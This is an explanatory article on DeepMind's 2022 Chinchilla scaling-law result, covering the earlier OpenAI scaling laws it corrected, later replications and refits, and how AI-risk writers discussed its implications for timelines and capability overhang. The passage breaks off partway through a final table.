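# Chinchilla's compute-optimal result and its reception as a safety-relevant finding

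## What did developers believe about scaling before Chinchilla?

In March 2022, the AI laboratory DeepMind announced Chinchilla, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while DeepMind's earlier model Gopher has 280 billion. DeepMind used about the same amount of computing to train each, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their largest models too big and training them on too little text. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI asked whether this meant that powerful AI would come sooner, whether developers would now run out of text, how much more the world's existing computers could do with a better training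 method alone, and whether DeepMind should have published the method.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A neural network is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters (N) is the usual measure of a model's size. Training text is split into tokens, which are fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens a model trains on. At each token, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

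Loss measures the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss.

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a short way to estimate it. Running one token through the network costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

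C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute was 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. This estimate omits the computation that relates each token to the others in its window of text, which is small as long as the network is wide compared with the window. GPT-3's width is about seventy times Kaplan and colleagues' threshold for this.

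Researchers still use the rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) extends it to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, by counting only the active parameters.

A fixed compute budget also fixes N times D. OpenAI could have spent GPT-3's compute on a model a tenth of the size trained on 3 trillion tokens, or on one ten times the size trained on 30 billion. Both seem like poor choices, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to learn all it could from the text, and one that is too large has learned too little by the time the compute runs out. The compute-optimal mix lies between these extremes and gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. A model with fewer tokens per parameter than this is undertrained, and one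 with more is overtrained.

### What OpenAI advised in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, went looking for the best mix by experiment. They trained a large number of small models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell along smooth curves of a kind that mathematicians call power laws. A scaling law is a formula of this sort: researchers fit it to experiments and use it to predict loss from parameters, tokens or compute. With only one ingredient in short supply at a time, the fits came out as:

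- loss ∝ N^−0.076, for parameters
- loss ∝ D^−0.095, for the size of the dataset
- loss ∝ C^−0.050, for compute, if the developer divides it in the best way

Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, doubling the dataset by about 6%, and using ten times the compute by about 11%. These returns were modest but held steady over more than six orders of magnitude. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered.

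Read quickly, these exponents seem to favour data over size, a puzzle that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. But the dataset formula describes a developer with a limited stock of text who trains until the model stops improving. A developer with a limited budget has to decide when to stop, and for that case Kaplan and colleagues fitted another curve, in which S is the number of times the training procedure updates the parameters and a and b are constants:

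L(N, S) = (a/N)^0.076 + (b/S)^0.76

The exponent on training length is ten times the exponent on model size. Doubling the updates removes about 41% of the training-length term, so nearly all the remaining loss soon comes from the model being too small. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the model's eventual level. They estimated that developers usually trained to within about 2% of that level. Stopping early with a model 2.7 times larger would give the same loss with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

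Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." From the same fits, they found that as the compute budget C grows, the optimal model size rises as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. They rounded this to a model 5 times larger and twice the data for ten times the compute, which Hoffmann and colleagues later restated as 5.5 times and 1.8 times. At a thousand times the compute, the same exponents would call for about 155 times the parameters but only 6.5 times the text.

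Kaplan and colleagues hedged their findings more than the findings' later influence would suggest. They had no theory of why their scaling laws held, and they noticed that the formulas contradicted each other at large scale. At roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and a trillion parameters, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than such a slowly growing dataset could support. The laws had to fail at or before that point, whose location was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues thought it was still many orders of magnitude away. Four months after their paper, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, a little over a third of their estimate.

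### The 300-billion-token habit

OpenAI's GPT-3 team wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that, based on Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. That is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 1.7 for the largest. They had more text available, since their filtered web crawl alone held 410 billion tokens and training used less than half of it. For GPT-3's compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues' fitted formula favored an even larger model, with 300 billion parameters or more, trained on less text.

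GPT-3's loss was close to the predicted curve, even though its training used two orders of magnitude more compute than the earlier experiments. This understandably raised confidence in the whole framework, but it didn't test the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. To test that, OpenAI would have had to train a smaller model on more text with the same compute and compare the two.

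Belief in scaling was far from universal at this stage. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen, an outsider to the labs, argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware and money to match GPT-3 but lacked OpenAI's conviction that increasing size alone would keep improving models. The mood changed quickly. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several participants in a workshop on GPT-3 expected the gains to continue in much larger models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, charted a burst of large-model announcements about a year after GPT-3, from companies in the United States, Britain, Israel, China and South Korea.

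Hoffmann and colleagues tabulated five of the largest dense models of the period. The last column here divides tokens by parameters.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
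| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

The LaMDA row is doubtful, because *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion training tokens for that model. Even with that many, LaMDA would have had fewer than five tokens per parameter. The other four rows show the habit, since developers trained all four models on about 300 billion tokens even though the largest is three times the size of the smallest.

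Kaplan and colleagues are only partly to blame for this. By the 6ND rule, MT-NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. According to their exponents, the best use of that increase would have been a model about twice GPT-3's size, trained on about 30% more text, or roughly 390 billion tokens. Microsoft and NVIDIA instead tripled the size and used slightly less text than OpenAI had. Developers seem to have adopted 300 billion tokens as a convention, along with the rest of GPT-3's training setup, and the 2020 advice made it easy not to question that number. The mistake in the advice itself, which DeepMind traced partly to how OpenAI had scheduled the learning rate in its experiments, went unnoticed for two years.

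Researchers also used the 2020 optimum to judge smaller experiments. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports trials for a planned model of more than 100 billion parameters. The trial models had 1.3 billion parameters and were each trained on 112 billion tokens, which the paper notes is well above Kaplan and colleagues' optimality threshold.

### Why people worried about AI risk were already watching

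Scaling laws let outsiders plot and extrapolate AI progress. In 2020, Gwern used a published curve to estimate that GPT-3's loss was about 1.73 and that a successor with a thousand times the compute would reach about 1.24. Gwern did not know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and had not heard of anyone who did.

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote about this gap between loss and ability. (They included Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who had guided the 2020 work at OpenAI.) They argued that because loss is predictable, a company can roughly predict what its money will buy, which "de-risks" the investment and attracts more developers. Particular skills are much harder to predict. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8%, and the full model 80%. Addition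 is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no reason why a dangerous skill could not appear in the same way, in a model that its developer had built because the loss curve made it look like a safe investment.

The laws also fed into forecasts, known as timelines, of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* counts the disagreement over timelines among the biggest unresolved debates in AI safety. The best-known forecast of the time, Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, or Bio Anchors, used a scaling law to work out how much training data a model of a given size would need. The two groups of researchers also knew each other. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Cotra for comments on their paper, and Cotra's project grew out of discussions with Amodei and the alignment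 researcher Paul Christiano.

A separate worry was that a capability overhang could let progress jump with little warning. An overhang is capability that existing hardware could already deliver if developers knew of a better method or applied one they had, so the jump would not require anyone to build a new chip. Gwern added that training a neural network takes millions of times more compute than running it, so whoever has the machines to train a powerful one can immediately run a great many copies of it.

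In 2020 the discussion of overhangs was mostly about money. Andy Jones, in the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang*, argued that the large technology companies could easily afford far bigger models and predicted that GPT-3 would prompt projects 100 times larger within months. Nine months later Jones called the post "shrill" and admitted that reality had fallen well short of those fears, while still believing there was room for much larger budgets. DeepMind's table supports the admission, since its most compute-intensive model, MT-NLG, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-3.

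Readers of Jones's post were already asking whether people should discuss such things in public. Gwern had commented under the post on why Google and DeepMind had not matched OpenAI, and another commenter objected that his remarks amounted to a persuasive essay for competing with OpenAI. The person who promoted the post on LessWrong also worried that talk of an overhang might encourage companies to scale up without regard for safety, but decided after some discussion that the post added little to that risk.

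## What did DeepMind do and find?

Hoffmann and colleagues redid OpenAI's calculation with larger models and a wider range of training lengths. They trained over 400 language models, with under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. They used these runs to estimate the compute-optimal mix of parameters and tokens in three ways. They then tested the estimates by training a single large model with roughly as much compute as Gopher used.

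The learning rate controls how far each update moves a model's parameters. Developers usually start with a high rate so that the model learns quickly, then lower it smoothly so that the model can settle. They have to choose the length of this schedule before training starts. A model partway through a long schedule is still making large, noisy adjustments, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues tried schedules from one to five times as long as the training run. Schedules more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the final loss, so they trained a separate model for each training length.

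### The lower envelope of the training curves

For their first estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues took models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, using schedules that varied in length by a factor of 16. Each run produces a curve of loss against the compute used so far. The lowest points across all the curves, one at each amount of compute, form a single curve called the lower envelope. Each point on it comes from a particular run, so it corresponds to a particular model size and number of tokens.

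They read off these pairs at 1,500 amounts of compute and fitted power laws to them. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as compute to the power 0.50. All the points on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run, as one would expect if a model does best just as its learning rate reaches its minimum.

### Fixed-compute profiles

Hoffmann and colleagues also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one. At each budget, the final losses plotted against model size form a U-shaped curve, with models that are too small on the left and too large on the right. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. They then fitted power laws to the nine lowest points, which gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

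These IsoFLOP profiles (iso meaning "equal") are probably the easiest of the paper's evidence to trust, because they compare only finished runs and don't rely on a theory about the shape of the loss. But they cover only nine compute budgets. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), an explanatory essay that two DeepMind researchers commented on in draft, notes that the uncertainty range for the parameter exponent, 0.46 to 0.53, is still rather wide. Gopher's budget was also about 190 times the largest of the nine, so applying the results to it required a long extrapolation.

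The training text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's private collection of web pages, books, news and code. To check that the result did not depend on this mixture, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two parts of it separately, with four compute budgets each. The parameter exponent was 0.50 on a set of public web pages and 0.53 on code.

### A formula for the loss

The remaining method was to fit one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

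L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The best fit was:

- E = 1.69
- A = 406.4 and α = 0.34
- B = 410.7 and β = 0.28

The optimal allocation follows with a little calculus. For a fixed budget C, the 6ND rule means that D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

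L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term shrinks and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the size term by exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in tokens would raise the data term. Solving for N and D:

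- N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))
- D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))
- where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

So the best split of extra compute depends only on α and β. If they were equal, parameters and tokens would both grow as C^0.5. Here α is slightly larger, so the benefit of extra parameters runs out a little sooner, and the exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

The calculation is sensitive to rounding. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the exponents to more decimal places, as 0.3392 and 0.2849. With these, the best model for Gopher's compute has 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. With the rounded exponents it would have only 32 billion parameters. (Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling: A replication attempt* later judged the fit itself to be poor, and its researchers published different constants.)

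| Method | Best size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
| IsoFLOP profiles | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | over 300 billion |

For a thousandfold increase in compute, DeepMind's exponents of 0.5 imply using about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as much training text. OpenAI's exponents imply about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much text.

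### How large models should have been

Hoffmann and colleagues used the lower envelope to list the compute and text at which a model of a given size would be optimal. Some of the rows are below. (Their running text gives slightly higher figures for a few of the same models.)

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion |
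| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 1/46 | 205.1 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221.3 | 21.2 trillion |

Each row has 20 to 22 tokens per parameter, hence the popular rule of thumb of 20. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7. For a model of GPT-3's size to be the right choice, OpenAI would have needed about twelve times as much compute and twelve times as much text.

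The ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain than the exponents. As *Thoughts on Chinchilla* points out, DeepMind's evidence supports a general rule only for how fast model size and data should grow with compute. The starting point can differ between datasets and network designs, and a developer needs a few small runs to find it. DeepMind's three methods also give different ratios at large scale. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the lower envelope gives 21.2 trillion tokens, the IsoFLOP profiles 26.5 trillion and the fitted formula 94.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to the fitting procedure, which treated many of the runs with the least compute as outliers. It therefore gave more weight to the runs with more compute, where the best models were smaller than a straight extrapolation would suggest. By all three estimates, Gopher was at least four times too big.

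### Why OpenAI had got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues offered two reasons, the learning-rate schedule and the size of the models.

Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for nearly all their training runs. The rate rose during a 3,000-update warm-up and then fell, reaching zero at update 250,000, after about 131 billion tokens. To estimate how good a model was after 10 billion tokens, they took its loss at that point in the full run. The learning rate had barely started to fall by then, so the loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended at 10 billion tokens. This made short runs look less useful than they were.

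Hoffmann and colleagues say this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They don't spell out every step, but their argument is presumably that the distortion is greatest at small budgets, where the best runs are short, and that it would favour smaller models trained on more tokens there. The distortion would fade as budgets grew and runs lengthened, so the best model size would seem to increase faster than it really does.

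Many people repeated this explanation, but it seems to account for only a small part of the gap. DeepMind had shown that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best division of compute. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the point by reproducing OpenAI's result and then correcting the set-up one step at a time, in over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent on model size changed as follows:

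| Set-up | Exponent on model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the network's final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decline of the learning rate to the run | 0.57 |
| Tuning other training settings for each model size, with no decline at all | 0.50 |

(OpenAI's raw measurement was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues brought it down to 0.73 by correcting for the number of tokens that each update processed.)

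Matching the learning-rate schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues eventually reached DeepMind's 0.50 with a learning rate that never declined. OpenAI had made two larger errors. It left the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible next token, out of its estimate of compute. That layer accounted for over 90% of the parameters that Porian and colleagues counted in their smallest model but only about 8% in their largest. OpenAI also used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models should have finished training before the warm-up ended.

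Pearce and Song reached a compatible answer mostly with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had counted a model's parameters without its embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song rewrote DeepMind's fitted formula in terms of non-embedding parameters, over the range of model sizes OpenAI had used, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

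DeepMind's remark about small models has held up better. Most of its runs used models with more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's used models with fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this mattered because the trend bends slightly as models grow. The later work suggests a simpler reason, that the omitted parts make up much of a small model but very little of a large one.

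### What the formula gives for Gopher and Chinchilla

Before the full-scale test, Hoffmann and colleagues ran a smaller one at 10²¹ FLOP. For that budget, OpenAI's law predicted an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, while the lower envelope predicted about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

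For Gopher's budget, the estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end for Chinchilla and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting both models into the fitted formula, with the paper's rounded constants, shows where the difference should come from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
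| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Having fewer parameters raises Chinchilla's loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, and the extra text lowers it by 0.088. Because loss is a logarithm, the net improvement of 0.057 means that Chinchilla would give the correct next token about 6% more probability, on a geometric average. The improvement is nearly a fifth of the loss that Gopher could in principle have avoided.

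More than four fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss is in the data term, which adding parameters could not have reduced. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. The exact figure means little because it applies the formula far beyond the experiments behind it, but it does show how heavily Gopher favored parameters over data. The predicted losses for the two actual models are also inexact. With Pearce and Song's extra decimal places, they become about 1.967 for Gopher and 1.920 for Chinchilla, and the gap shrinks to 0.046.

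### The head-to-head test

Chinchilla often beat Gopher by a wide margin. DeepMind's tests included MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects on which guessing would get 25%, and 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied language tasks.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
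| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA, with 10 examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The MMLU score was above what professional forecasters had expected for June 2023. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and lost in four:

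- college mathematics, 32.0% against 37.0%
- econometrics, 38.6% against 43.0%
- moral scenarios, 36.5% against 40.2%
- formal logic, 33.3% against 35.7%

Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on four BIG-bench tasks. The largest gaps were in detecting dark humour (66.2% against 83.1%) and interpreting ambiguous newspaper headlines (47.6% against 63.6%). The other two tasks concerned mathematical induction and logical arguments, but these results don't show that a smaller model is worse at formal reasoning, because Chinchilla was better than Gopher at abstract algebra and at elementary and high-school mathematics.

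Chinchilla also narrowly beat the much larger MT-NLG on LAMBADA and on all but one of the common-sense tests they shared. The conference version of the paper compares Chinchilla with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that came out at about the same time. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that PaLM did better, but with about five times the compute.

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it also needs only about a quarter of the memory to run and about a quarter of the compute for each answer. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice would have trained a larger model, which would use more compute every time someone ran it.

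Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than parameter count and amount of training data. Chinchilla used a newer optimizer, kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the newer optimizer and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss by themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure how much of Chinchilla's lead came from these changes. Chinchilla also used about 17% more compute than Gopher by the 6ND rule, although DeepMind treats the two as equal. These differences seem unlikely to explain a ten-point gain on BIG-bench from a model a quarter of the size, but they mean that the size of the gain is not an exact measure of the benefit of balancing parameters and data.

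Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on tests of how well a model predicts existing text, and more on MMLU and BIG-bench.

### Limits that DeepMind acknowledged

Large training runs are expensive, so DeepMind had only two comparable ones, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at sizes between those and its small experiments. It did not repeat any run to see how much the results varied by chance. Hoffmann and colleagues argue in the conference version's checklist that the trends are regular enough to suggest very little noise.

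They also assumed that the best model size follows a power law, but their data deviated from one. When they fitted separate lines to the lowest-compute, middle and highest-compute thirds of the lower envelope, the slopes differed. At high compute, the best size grew more slowly than a power law would predict. If this continued, even Chinchilla's recipe would give very large models too many parameters.

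Finally, the experiments covered less than one pass over the data, so they did not test what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it. Chinchilla's own training repeated some text, with 1.24 passes over the main web collection and 3.4 over Wikipedia, but it used less than one pass over most of the other sources, including the books and the code.

### Remarks on risk

The paper's discussion of harm is short and concerns what a language model might write. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted passages each from Gopher and Chinchilla and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a difference they considered negligible. They concluded that a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more toxic. In their closing discussion, they write that Chinchilla seems less affected by bias and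 toxicity than Gopher, which these scores do not support.

DeepMind tested for gender bias by checking whether the models could work out which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to. Chinchilla was right 78.3% of the time and Gopher 71.4%. The gain was 3.2 percentage points for male pronouns, 8.3 for female and 9.2 for neutral ones. It was largest, at 10 points, for sentences where a female pronoun went against a stereotype about occupations.

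DeepMind's researchers also saw a drawback to their advice, because training on trillions of tokens means scraping more toxic language and private information from the web, even if the proportion stays the same. They called for larger datasets to be collected and inspected carefully. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla to the public, and in the document describing the model's intended uses, it warned against using the model to produce disinformation or other harmful text.

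Hoffmann and colleagues do not discuss whether the finding might speed up AI development. In response to the conference checklist's question about negative effects on society, they point to that document and to their appendix on bias and toxicity. In the same checklist, they explain that the code and data are proprietary but that they have given clear instructions for reproducing the scaling method. They end the paper's main text by saying that the methods "are easy to reproduce in new settings", which they evidently regarded as a strength. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the work an Outstanding Paper award in 2022, under the title *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*.

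## Has the result held up, and is it still followed?

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a rule that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, and a formula for calculating the exact amounts. Later researchers have confirmed the rule several times, but they have also found a mistake in how DeepMind fitted the formula. Most developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter anyway, mainly because a smaller model costs less to run.

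### Epoch AI's replication

DeepMind published the losses of its 400-odd training runs in a scatter plot, not as numbers. Each dot is a run, placed by compute and model size and coloured by loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from this plot. They saved it as a vector file, which lists the position and colour of every dot, and used the axis labels and colour scale to convert these to numbers. The scale has only 256 colours, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01.

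They recovered 245 runs this way and set aside five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unexpectedly high losses. Fitting DeepMind's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the other 240 gave different constants:

| Constant | DeepMind, unrounded | Epoch AI's refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
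| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The large uncertainty in B is less alarming than it looks, because raising B and β together leaves the curve almost unchanged over the range of the data.

DeepMind's confidence interval revealed the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent on model size as 0.46, with a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which doesn't contain 0.46. The equivalent range from the refit is about fifty times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to get an interval as narrow as the one it reported, but it probably had fewer than 500.

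One of DeepMind's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the error is barely improving. DeepMind's program averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made each improvement hundreds of times smaller. DeepMind had estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of its data. Those fits also stopped close to where they started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

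Rounding β to 0.28 in the published paper inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The rounding accounts for most of the visible misfit, but even the unrounded constants fit the recovered data significantly worse than Epoch AI's do.

The correction supports DeepMind's main conclusion. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, and an exponent on model size of 0.51. For models using 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is much less precise and is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

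### Should size and data still grow together?

Refitting DeepMind's runs can't show whether other people's models behave the same way, so new experiments are better evidence. Porian and colleagues matched DeepMind's exponent of 0.50 on one dataset and came close, at 0.518, on the other. Under OpenAI's set-up, the best ratio on a large set of web pages had ranged from 8 to 1,536 tokens per parameter, depending on the compute budget. After the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16. All their models were small, so this confirms the rule only at small scale.

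The algebra in Pearce and Song also shows how much leaving out the embeddings matters. The embedding table grows only as the cube root of the rest of the model, so omitting it effectively divides α by three in the smallest models. With the refitted constants, the exponent on model size is β/(β + α/3), or 0.76, for the smallest models and β/(β + α), or 0.51, for very large ones. Pearce and Song also tested DeepMind's learning-rate explanation by training each model for several lengths, each with its own schedule. This raised their exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind had suggested it would fall.

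Google's PaLM 2 team also found that model size and training data should grow equally, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. The Chinese company DeepSeek found roughly the same, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the text was of higher quality, which suggests that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not universal.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also noticed that the standard formula for calculating parameter counts from model dimensions doesn't reproduce any of the 50 counts in DeepMind's paper. The discrepancy averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. Changing one factor in the formula reproduces 44 of the counts. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with the reported counts and with those from each version of the formula, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. It fell by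 only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what it would take to break the result:

- Multiplying every count by the same number, from a thousandth to a thousand, changed the best ratio but usually left it constant as compute grew.
- Adding or subtracting 4 to 40 million parameters made the ratio drift with compute, because α moved between 0.20 and 0.48.
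- Exaggerating or compressing the differences between small and large models also made it drift.
- Random noise mostly made the estimates less certain.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the result withstands sizable errors. That seems fair for the errors DeepMind could plausibly have made. But an α of 0.20 or 0.48 would put the exponent on model size at roughly 0.65 or 0.43, and adding a constant is an error similar to miscounting embeddings. The study also reuses the runs that Epoch AI recovered, so it tests how DeepMind counted parameters but adds no new training runs.

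DeepMind's IsoFLOP method also has a flaw. It fits parabolas to the curve of loss against model size, but Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this curve is not a parabola. When α and β differ, the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the real minimum. If the tested sizes are centred on the best one, the shift is the same proportion at every budget, so the method gets the exponent right but the recommended size wrong. With DeepMind's constants the error is at most a few per cent, but badly centred experiments can cause larger errors.

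Czech and colleagues fitted the published data behind Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, using both the parabola method and a direct fit of the whole formula. The parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60% higher. At the scale of Meta's largest model, that mistake would waste about 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million. The waste is fairly small for such a large error because the loss changes slowly near its lowest point.

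### Could sheer size have beaten Chinchilla?

In *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular post about whether developers would run out of training text, the blogger nostalgebraist concluded from DeepMind's constants that no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could ever match Chinchilla, however large. Besiroglu and colleagues list the post among the works that relied on DeepMind's faulty fit.

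The claim is easy to check. An infinitely large model has no size term, and E is the same for both models, so it cancels out. The claim is true only if

B/(300 billion)^β − B/(1.4 trillion)^β > A/(70 billion)^α

The left side is how much Chinchilla gained from its extra text, and the right side is how much it lost by having only 70 billion parameters.

| Constants | Gain from extra text | Chinchilla's size term | Loss of an infinite model on 300 billion tokens | Chinchilla's loss |
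|---|---|---|---|---|
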